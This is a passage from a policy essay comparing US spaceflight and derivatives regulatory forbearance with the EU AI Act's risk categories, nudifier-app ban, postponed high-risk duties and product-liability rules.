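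But the FAA already had requirements about human error, under its powers to protect the public. Scientific American reports that in 2013 the agency waived some of them for Scaled, although the company had never asked for a waiver. FAA managers also filtered out some of their staff's questions before they reached the company. The NTSB addressed eight of its ten recommendations to the FAA's space office, which later revised its procedures for waivers and inspections. The main failing before the crash was therefore that the FAA used its existing powers poorly, and a trigger that only permits new rules does little to correct that.

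### Eight years became twenty-three

The original ban would have ended in December 2012. Congress has extended it eight times.

| Law passed | New end of the ban |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | April 2016 |
| November 2015 | October 2023 |
| September 2023 | January 2024 |
| December 2023 | March 2024 |
| March 2024 | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 2028 |

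The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated on 17 November, still gives 1 January 2028 as the end date.

Congress had a reasonable excuse for the early extensions. It had set the ban's length in years, but after 2004 no American company flew anyone to space until 2018, so there was little to learn from. By May 2025 companies had flown 51 missions with people on board, most of them since 2021, and no passenger has died.

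That record is still too short to show how safe the craft are. Of 36 suborbital flights, one ended in catastrophe, a rate of 2.8%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from less than 0.1% to about 15%. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to use designs with an estimated chance of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. A craft with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on each flight would have more than a one in three chance of completing 50 flights safely. To learn much from so few flights, the FAA would need test results and reports of near misses as well as a count of crashes.

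The ban also left the FAA less prepared to regulate once it ended. FAA officials told GAO that they couldn't hire people for responsibilities the agency had no legal authority to carry out. The FAA's industry advisers then warned that it might lack the money and staff to regulate passenger safety. A government could keep extending a ban on those grounds, because each extension gives the agency another reason not to hire.

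In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were both ready for a new system. A committee the FAA had set up to gather the industry's views disagreed in April 2025, finding no "urgent need" for one while the industry was at an early stage. Before the latest extension of the ban, the FAA expected final rules in about April 2028, roughly three and a half years after the committee was due to report. If the FAA needs another three and a half years from January 2028, the rules will arrive in mid-2031.

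A fatal accident could bring safety rules sooner, but the rules might be worse. Most of the people RAND interviewed expected Congress to demand regulation immediately if passengers died, and they thought it would be better to write rules carefully beforehand.

### RAND's assessment

In 2015 Congress ordered an independent study of whether the industry and the government were ready for safety regulation. Ligor and colleagues carried it out for RAND between May and December 2022. They reviewed published evidence and interviewed officials, companies, outside experts and the bodies that write technical standards. They judged readiness using five factors adapted from research on energy technology, including whether companies understood the regulatory process and whether rules could improve safety without holding back the technology.

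Congress had hoped that companies would agree on voluntary standards during the ban. RAND found 20 relevant published standards but no common set that the industry had adopted. Each company followed its own safety practices and treated them as trade secrets, so the researchers couldn't check them. The researchers also asked for the consent forms that passengers sign, but nobody would provide one, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether passengers understand what they are accepting.

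The companies may well be careful. All seven operators that GAO interviewed said they did more for the people on board than the rules require, or planned to. One described a backup for the parachute-like device that brings its passengers down. Companies also have a strong motive to be careful, since a fatal accident could ruin the company responsible and scare away other companies' customers. RAND took this motive seriously but found no evidence of how well it protects passengers.

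Companies told RAND that regulation would be expensive, but none could say how much it would cost. RAND replied that nobody can estimate the cost of rules that don't exist, and that ending the ban would let the FAA draft proposals and compare their costs with their benefits. This is a good argument because the FAA can drop a proposal that turns out to cost too much.

RAND advised Congress to let the ban lapse in October 2023, give the FAA more resources and continue work on voluntary standards. It didn't recommend any particular safety rule. It also described a compromise in which Congress would extend the ban but let the FAA require companies to share safety data. That requirement would have addressed the main weakness of the learning period while barely limiting companies' design choices. Congress has instead extended the ban five times since RAND's report.

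The FAA paid for RAND's study and stood to gain authority from its recommendations, and many of the findings rest on anonymous interviews. But RAND saw firsthand that the companies refused to share their practices and consent forms, so that finding doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of regulation.

### "Strategic forbearance" for AI

In comments to the White House in 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to legal policy, recommended "strategic forbearance" for AI, citing the 2004 Act as a successful precedent. Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they watched how AI systems failed in practice, and would write targeted rules later. ICLE argues that this preserves the option to decide later, with better information. It also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies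 design, train and test AI models, though states could still enforce their general laws.

ICLE is right that the Act did more than leave companies alone, since the FAA kept its licensing powers and passengers received warnings. But its account is too favourable in two ways. It describes a ban lasting until 2023 without mentioning that the original period was eight years. It also says operators remain liable under tort law, which is true for people on the ground but mostly untrue for passengers, because of the waivers.

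ICLE credits the Act with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. The ban on passenger safety rules probably had little to do with these advances. Only about 10% of commercial space operations in 2023 carried people, and companies needed FAA approval for the others too. The FAA would have no authority over space stations in orbit even without the ban. SpaceX, the company that flies people to orbit, generally follows NASA's safety standards, so its good record is partly due to requirements that NASA, a demanding customer, set in advance.

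The comparison with AI is weakest for people who never agreed to take a risk. Space tourists are few, and they know that rockets are dangerous. A job applicant may never find out that software rejected her, and a victim of AI-assisted fraud never accepted the risk. The 2004 Act left the FAA free to protect people who hadn't agreed to the danger. An AI law modelled on it would hold back rules that protect informed adults from risks to themselves, but allow licences and tests that protect everybody else. ICLE would rely mainly on existing law for both groups, although it would let federal agencies set performance standards in their own fields.

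An agency that keeps those powers may not use them strictly. In October 2026 the FAA decided to accept more risk to aircraft from falling space debris (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). Airline passengers haven't consented to that risk. In November the agency proposed changes to its rules on aborting flights and on re-entry, ahead of a wider overhaul of licensing in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). The ban on passenger safety rules doesn't affect any of these changes.

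AI accidents are also harder to see and to trace. When SpaceShipTwo broke up, investigators had cockpit video and flight data, and they knew who had built and flown it. A biased hiring system can reject thousands of people without any one event that looks like an accident, and several companies may have contributed to it. The Act's trigger would also be awkward to apply to AI, because the regulator must name the design feature or practice that contributed to the harm. Investigators could name SpaceShipTwo's feather lock, but with an AI model, it may be easier to identify a practice, such as releasing an update without testing it, than a faulty part.

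Waiting to regulate makes more sense for AI than for rockets in one respect. A chatbot with millions of users can reveal more problems in a week than private spaceflight has in twenty years, and its developer can often change it quickly. A learning period for AI could therefore be much shorter if companies had to report what went wrong.

The spaceflight model would suit, for example, an app that uses AI to plan marathon training for adults. The runner chooses to use it, can understand a warning about injury and bears most of the risk. But there would be no good reason to copy the waivers, and a runner injured by careless advice should still be able to sue.

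## Derivatives and the financial crisis of 2008

Four years before it restrained the FAA, Congress similarly restricted regulation of a much larger industry, privately negotiated derivatives. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 kept federal agencies from writing most rules for these contracts, with no end date and no exception for accidents. In September 2008 the insurance group AIG, a large seller of these contracts, ran out of cash, and the US government rescued it. People still disagree about how much the Act contributed to the wider crisis.

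### How a credit default swap works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on regulated exchanges. Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are those that two parties negotiate privately. Most have ordinary uses. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can swap its uncertain interest payments for fixed ones.

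A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a company's bonds and pays a seller $100,000 a year for five years of protection. If the company defaults and the bonds are then worth $4 million, the seller pays the bank the $6 million difference. If the company doesn't default in those five years, the seller keeps the premiums.

The seller can get into trouble long before any default. Suppose that after a year the company looks weaker, and new protection costs $300,000 a year. The bank pays $200,000 a year less than that for its remaining four years of cover, so its contract is now worth up to $800,000, and the seller has lost the same amount on paper. Many contracts let the buyer demand some or all of that amount as collateral, which the seller gets back if the bonds turn out to be sound.

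The buyer doesn't have to own the bonds, so a swap can also be a bet that a company will fail. Sirri (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Credit Default Swaps*, told Congress that derivatives tied to a typical company's debt could cover a much larger amount than the debt itself.

### The dispute of 1998

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, exempted many OTC derivatives from most of its rules in 1993 but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC asked the public whether those exemptions still made sense. By mid-1997, the main interest-rate and currency contracts had a notional value (the amount on which the parties calculate payments) of $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the level at the end of 1994. The contracts themselves were worth about 3% of that. Some pension funds and school districts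 had also lost money on derivatives.

The CFTC asked about capital, clearing, recordkeeping and reporting, among other things. It invited arguments for both looser and stricter rules, and promised that any new requirements would not apply to existing contracts.

Other senior officials had already pressed the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, not to go ahead, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. On the day she published the request, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in a statement released by the U.S. Treasury (1998) that they had "grave concerns" about it. In June they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

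Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, gave their reasons in his July testimony, *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The most technical was that futures generally had to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC treated swaps as futures, courts might refuse to enforce some existing contracts. This was a real problem, but Congress could have solved it by declaring the contracts enforceable, without stopping any agency from regulating them.

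Summers also argued that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions, able to protect themselves against fraud and against a counterparty that couldn't pay. Because each had its own money at stake, he expected private discipline to replace much of the need for regulation. He thought anyone who wanted more regulation should have to show the need for it. The argument about sophisticated parties is a good answer to the worry that dealers will cheat their customers, but it doesn't address harm to people outside the contract. Summers mentioned only briefly that derivatives might worsen a sudden market decline.

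His other main concern was that business would leave for London and other centres. The evidence was thin, mostly conversations with people in the market and anecdotes, such as one about a software company that chose to do its derivatives business in Britain. The industry also told the U.S. Treasury that much swap business had moved abroad after an earlier legal scare. The concern was still reasonable, since a bank can sign a swap almost anywhere.

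### A missed warning

Two months after Summers testified, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. It had borrowed heavily to make bets in many markets, and after Russia defaulted on its debt, bets that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The banks that traded with LTCM knew their own contracts with it but not the size of its positions elsewhere. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared a sudden failure would spread, so it brought together 14 financial firms, which put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

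The sophisticated parties Summers had described failed to protect themselves. But the firms paid for the rescue without public money, and the economy kept growing, so supporters of restraint could also see LTCM as proof that the market could recover from its own failures.

In October 1998 Congress temporarily barred new CFTC rules on swaps. Its agriculture committees then asked the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the four agencies, for recommendations. By the time the group reported in November 1999, Born had left the CFTC. The group favoured excluding most financial swaps from the law the CFTC administers, and the Senate Agriculture Committee described the findings as unanimous. The CFTC withdrew its 1998 request the same month.

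The 2000 Act followed these recommendations. It excluded contracts on interest rates, currencies and credit risk between eligible parties, such as banks, insurers and companies with more than $10 million in assets. It also overrode state laws that might have applied and barred the SEC from making rules for swaps linked to securities, although the SEC could still pursue fraud. Jickling (2003) writes in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act* that Congress passed the law inside a larger bill as its last act of the session.

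Congress banned rules on derivatives even though a near miss had already happened, whereas the spaceflight law of 2004 let the FAA write rules after one.

### AIG's losses

AIG sold its swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that by the end of 2007 it had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. Most of this was fairly safe. Banks, mainly in Europe, had bought $379 billion of it to reduce the capital that regulators required them to hold, and those swaps lost only 0.1% of their notional value in 2008. The disaster came from $78 billion of swaps on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of other debts. Many of these pools included risky mortgages.

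AIG did not have to set aside reserves for these swaps, as an insurer would for a policy, and state insurance regulators had no authority over them. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports that AIG also sold them without putting up initial collateral or hedging the risk. Buyers accepted this largely because AIG had an excellent credit rating. As long as AIG kept a high rating, Goldman Sachs, for instance, could demand collateral only after a CDO's value had fallen by 4%.

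As house prices fell, the buyers demanded more.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded ($bn) | Collateral AIG had posted ($bn) | Shortfall ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Demands for collateral jumped on 15 September, when three agencies cut AIG's rating and many buyers became entitled to more collateral under their contracts. Each buyer had negotiated a sensible protection for itself, but together these clauses meant that AIG owed the most cash when it was least able to pay.

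On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. The assistance available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion, and the House Oversight Committee (2012) put payments to the swap buyers at $62.1 billion. The government later got back more than it had put in, so these figures measure the money it had to risk rather than taxpayer losses.

AIG's executives had insisted that the CDOs would eventually pay in full and that panic had pushed their prices too low. McDonald and Paulson followed AIG's mortgage investments until 2014 and found that several had suffered permanent losses.

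After-the-fact remedies worked poorly here, even though buyers knew who owed them money and had written contracts. AIG could not pay what it owed, and workers who lost their jobs in the recession had no claim against it. The rescue then paid the buyers in full, so they never bore the loss that was supposed to make them choose sellers carefully.

### Why the losses came together

Ordinary insurance works because houses don't usually all burn down in the same year. A seller with $100 million might sell 100 swaps, each with a 2% chance of costing it $10 million, for an expected loss of $20 million. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than ten, which would ruin the seller, is below one in 100,000. If one event would cause all of them, the expected loss is the same, but the seller has a 2% chance of owing $1 billion and being able to pay only a tenth of it.

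AIG was closer to the second case. Its CDOs contained different loans from different places, but most depended on American house prices not falling. The same problem arises in any activity where many failures can share one cause, as when thousands of products use the same AI model.

AIG also took on mortgage risk through a second business, securities lending. Its life insurance companies lent out securities in exchange for cash, and another part of the group invested much of that cash in assets tied to mortgages. AIG lost about $21 billion on this in 2008. Financial Products had decided in late 2005 to stop adding to its mortgage risk, just as the securities-lending business was taking on more.

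### How much the Act mattered

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, and in January 2011 it split along party lines. The six Democratic appointees formed the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point". They argued that swaps contributed in three ways:

- Protection from sellers such as AIG made investors more willing to buy risky mortgage securities.
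- Swaps made it possible to create synthetic CDOs, which held no mortgages and let several investors bet on the same ones.
- Once the crisis began, hidden contracts between large firms spread panic, because nobody knew who would fail next.

Born was one of the six, so she was partly judging a dispute she had lost. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) goes further than the majority and calls the Act the main cause of the crisis, because it removed old legal limits on speculation.

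Three of the four Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), dissented together in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They list ten essential causes, including cheap credit from abroad, bad mortgages, careless credit ratings and too little capital, and point out that banks also failed in European countries with stricter rules. They compare much of the crisis to food poisoning, where people fall ill because they ate the same thing, rather than flu, which spreads from person to person. Many firms failed because they had all bet on housing, and better rules for swaps wouldn't have saved them.

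However, they attribute AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation, and they say officials rescued the company because its default could have set off others. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for the crisis and saw no evidence that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to it (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

Later research also complicates the case against the Act. Peirce's *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* uses AIG's losses in securities lending to question whether more oversight would prevent another crisis. State regulators supervised AIG's life insurers, yet McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of the eleven largest of these insurers would have had negative capital without the rescue. The economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick put more weight on a run by short-term lenders, which didn't depend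 on swaps.

The timing counts against Stout's view too. Most swaps between large institutions had been exempt since 1993, so the Act mainly confirmed their status and made it hard to change. Even if regulators had kept the power to regulate these swaps, they might not have used it. The Commission's majority found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the Commission considered weak.

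On this evidence, the Act probably didn't cause the housing losses, which would have produced a serious recession anyway. It more likely let AIG take on obligations it couldn't meet, and left officials unsure of the consequences when AIG failed to meet them.

### Exposure that regulators couldn't see

In its annual report for 2006, AIG gave only the total of its credit default swaps, $483.6 billion. It first told the public about the CDO swaps in August 2007. The Federal Reserve received warning signs over the following year, but its officials told the GAO that they became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008.

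No law required anyone to record who had traded credit default swaps, how much or when. A private company, Deriv/SERV, confirmed more than 80% of credit derivatives trades by 2008, but Sirri testified that the SEC had no authority to look at its data to supervise risk. When the SEC investigated possible manipulation, the records it collected from traders were incomplete and inconsistent. It couldn't require better ones, because the 2000 Act barred it from making rules for these swaps. In November 2008, the SEC asked Congress to repeal the ban so that it could require recordkeeping and reporting.

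This made the 2000 Act a poor way to wait for evidence. A duty to report information would have let officials see the risk growing while leaving traders free to make the same contracts. The CFTC had asked about recordkeeping and reporting, among other subjects, in 1998.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires parties to report all OTC derivatives to data repositories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. Many standard swaps must also go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and pays if one of them fails. Clearing protects firms from each other's failures, but it makes the failure of a clearing house more dangerous.

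Reports wouldn't necessarily have prevented AIG's collapse. The Federal Reserve had warnings about bad mortgage lending and the power to restrict it, but did little. Still, a regulator with complete records in 2006 could have seen that AIG had sold tens of billions of dollars of protection on similar assets, and asked how it would pay.

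## The EU AI Act and its list of regulated uses

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in almost every industry, whereas Congress dealt with spaceflight and derivatives separately. The Act regulates some uses in advance, leaves most others alone, and sets out procedures for moving a use between groups. A 2026 amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, which the original Act had covered mainly with a labelling rule. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk uses by a year or more.

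### Four groups of uses

| Group | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Reading workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use a system for this |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; marking exams; scoring people's credit; safety parts of medical devices | The company must meet safety and quality requirements before sale |
| Transparency only | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
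| Everything else | Spam filters; video games | Nothing specific to the use |

A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that already needs outside inspection, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Companies must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most listed uses, they check their own compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that outside assessment of listed uses currently concerns only biometric systems. Meeting the high-risk requirements is therefore much less demanding than getting a new drug approved.

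The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can list all the uses of these models. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

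### What the Act leaves alone

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission compared regulating every AI system with voluntary labels, separate laws for each sector, and rules for high-risk uses only. It chose rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, and estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

Lawmakers also made narrower choices. The entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final Act left them to the Digital Services Act. Investment advice isn't listed either, so the Act would only require the chatbot in the pension example to make clear that it was AI, though financial law might require more.

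Leaving a use off the list can also restrict how national governments regulate it. While the Act was still a draft, Kaminski pointed out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that it would prevent EU countries from passing divergent laws, including more protective ones.

The fraud exemption is clearly forbearance, but the last group also includes uses that nobody had thought of in 2021. The Act's omission of those uses is closer to neglect. The reviews and the procedures for moving a use to another group are supposed to correct such omissions.

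### Why regulate AI before harm?

Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sets out the arguments for regulating AI in advance, some of which she has made herself. Victims often can't trace the cause of their harm because AI systems are opaque. Programmers may not foresee what a system will do. Lawsuits are expensive because they require experts. Many harms are also systemic, meaning they are spread over large groups and hard to observe. They involve trade-offs, such as efficiency against fairness, that a regulator is better suited to weigh than a judge deciding one dispute. Advance rules can change a system's design for everyone, without waiting for someone to prove who caused a harm.

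One of her examples is software that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Researchers found that this error cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. A patient who missed out would have had almost no way of knowing, and researchers found the evidence only by comparing large groups.

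Kaminski nevertheless warns that this kind of regulation has predictable gaps:

- It usually assumes that people will use the technology, and tries to repair it rather than asking whether anyone should use it at all.
- It works best on harms that regulators can measure, and can disguise political choices as technical ones.
- It doesn't usually compensate the people who get hurt.
- It lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide, and industry may capture the process of revising it.

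She also finds that AI laws make too little use of post-release tools, such as mandatory off switches and thresholds for shutting a system down. The draft Act did better than most on this point because it required monitoring after sale and allowed recalls.

These objections are to relying on advance regulation alone. Kaminski thinks advance regulation may suit AI well enough in many ways, provided other law fills the gaps.

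### The rules for moving a use

| Change | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add a use to the high-risk list | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed |
| Remove a use from the list | The same | It no longer poses significant risks, and overall protection doesn't fall |
| Exempt one system from the list | The company that supplies it | The system does only a limited task and doesn't profile people |
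| Designate a model as having systemic risk | The Commission | The model is very capable or has a comparable impact |
| Add a new area or a prohibited use | Parliament and the Council, through new legislation | None fixed in advance |

Article 7, as published by Better Regulation, lets the Commission add a use whose risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, and how easily someone can correct the result. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

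These criteria cover much of what the economic theory recommends, but they leave out whether companies could pay for the harm and what enforcement would cost. The last criterion is whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* shows. Better liability law therefore can't count under that criterion as a reason to leave a use unregulated. Shavell, by contrast, treats the threat of damages as the main alternative to safety rules.

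The Commission may also be unable, for now, to add a dangerous new use to the list, even if it has the evidence. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date the article applies, because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains it.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls under a listed use if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts job applications by language might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants wouldn't, because it profiles them, and a system under a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

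The company makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons before release, register the system in a public database and show them to authorities on request. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025. Lawmakers kept it but no longer require companies to publish a short summary of their reasons. Outsiders can now see which exemption a company claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies, which makes a wrong claim harder to spot.

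**Designating a model.** The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. This is the quickest procedure in the Act because it starts with a measurement and concerns one model at a time.

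Every year the Commission must consider whether the high-risk and prohibited lists need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also review the eight areas and the transparency duties. No one is required to act on the results of these reviews.

### From a label to a ban

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. They were already known when the EU wrote the Act, since the app DeepNude had caused an outcry in 2019. The Act nevertheless treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception to be solved with labels, which don't help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

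Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Targeted and Ignored* why other EU laws didn't stop the harm. Those laws took effect only after an image existed, relied on victims to find and report it, and placed their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material was on small sites, often abroad. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" such material, including about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Others had looser connections, such as a page linking their biography to a nudification app.

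The immediate cause of the ban was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports global outrage early that year over nude images Grok had made of people without their consent. The EU then adopted the ban in less than a year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, mainly to simplify the Act |
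| Early 2026 | Outrage over Grok; Parliament's negotiating position adds a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The Act's quicker procedures could not have produced this result, because they apply only to the high-risk list and general-purpose models. A new prohibition requires full legislation, and the original Act took more than three years to pass. Lawmakers moved fast in 2026 because a bill amending the Act was already under negotiation. If a similar scandal had happened a year later, a ban might have taken much longer.

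The ban covers two kinds of system. The first is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The second foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A general image generator therefore stays legal if it has such safeguards. The ban also excludes cartoons, medical images and images made with consent. In Kaminski's terms, lawmakers decided that the first kind of system shouldn't exist and that developers should repair the second.

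The case for acting in advance was strong. Operators are often anonymous or abroad, so victims have trouble suing them, and nobody can reliably remove an image once it spreads. Society also loses very little when an app built for this purpose disappears.

Enforcing the ban is harder. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated image to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test can't prove that a site would do the same to a real person without consent, which is what the law forbids. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators may need to see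 how the sites process photographs, or to test them with real images that people have donated.

One day is too short to judge a ban, but some of the delay was avoidable. Austria hadn't named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026). The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A small anonymous site may never pay. Companies with large businesses in Europe are much easier to reach, so the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

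### High-risk duties postponed

The duties for uses on the high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU published the new dates nine days before the first original deadline (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026).

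The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. It can be sensible to delay a rule that companies can't interpret and nobody can enforce, because the rule would cost money and protect few people. But the EU and its member states were responsible for much of the preparation, and their lateness means that people exposed to biased hiring software must wait longer for protection.

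The Commission had wanted the duties to start soon after it confirmed that standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament preferred fixed dates because they are more predictable, as the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Fixed dates also prevent the Commission from deciding when the duties start. Lawmakers could still extend the dates again, as the US Congress did eight times with its ban on spaceflight safety rules.

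Some systems could stay exempt long after 2027. The Act's high-risk duties generally don't apply to a version of a system that is already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the same version for years. Sixteen more months of sales will leave more software permanently outside the rules, although most companies will probably want to update theirs. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

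### Suing over AI in Europe

Kaminski's point about compensation matters more while the duties are on hold. The Commission had planned two liability laws to accompany the Act, but only one was adopted.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was careless, courts could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary.

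That other law is the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must show that a defective product harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive makes three changes that matter for AI.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it is inside a physical object. American courts have mostly refused to treat software as a product. The directive exempts free open-source software if nobody supplies it commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from its later updates or from its failure to provide safety updates.

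Courts can order the disclosure of relevant evidence when a claimant makes a plausible case and asks for it, but they must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Such orders could reveal some of what stayed hidden when American courts dismissed suits under Section 230.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if:

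- the company doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

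In Shavell's terms, these changes raise the chance of a successful suit, which makes it safer to hold off on advance regulation where the Directive applies. But the Directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. So it wouldn't help the man who lost his pension or a job applicant rejected by biased software, though European discrimination and data protection law might help the applicant. The withdrawn directive could have made some claims for such losses easier.

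The runner injured by an AI training plan has a better chance, but even her case is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a toxic reaction after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Under the revised Directive, information isn't a product. An app company could therefore argue that its training plan is only information, and the runner could answer that the software that wrote it was defective.

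The Directive has two other limits that matter for new technology. In most countries, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so victims may go uncompensated for harm from the same dangers that a government is waiting to learn about. The Directive also doesn't require companies to carry insurance, so it doesn't protect victims when a developer can't pay.

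The postponement also weakens the Directive. A claimant injured by a high-risk system could probably have established a defect by showing a breach of the AI Act's safety duties. Until those duties apply, she will have to prove the defect another way.

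## Companion chatbots, from lawsuits to statutes

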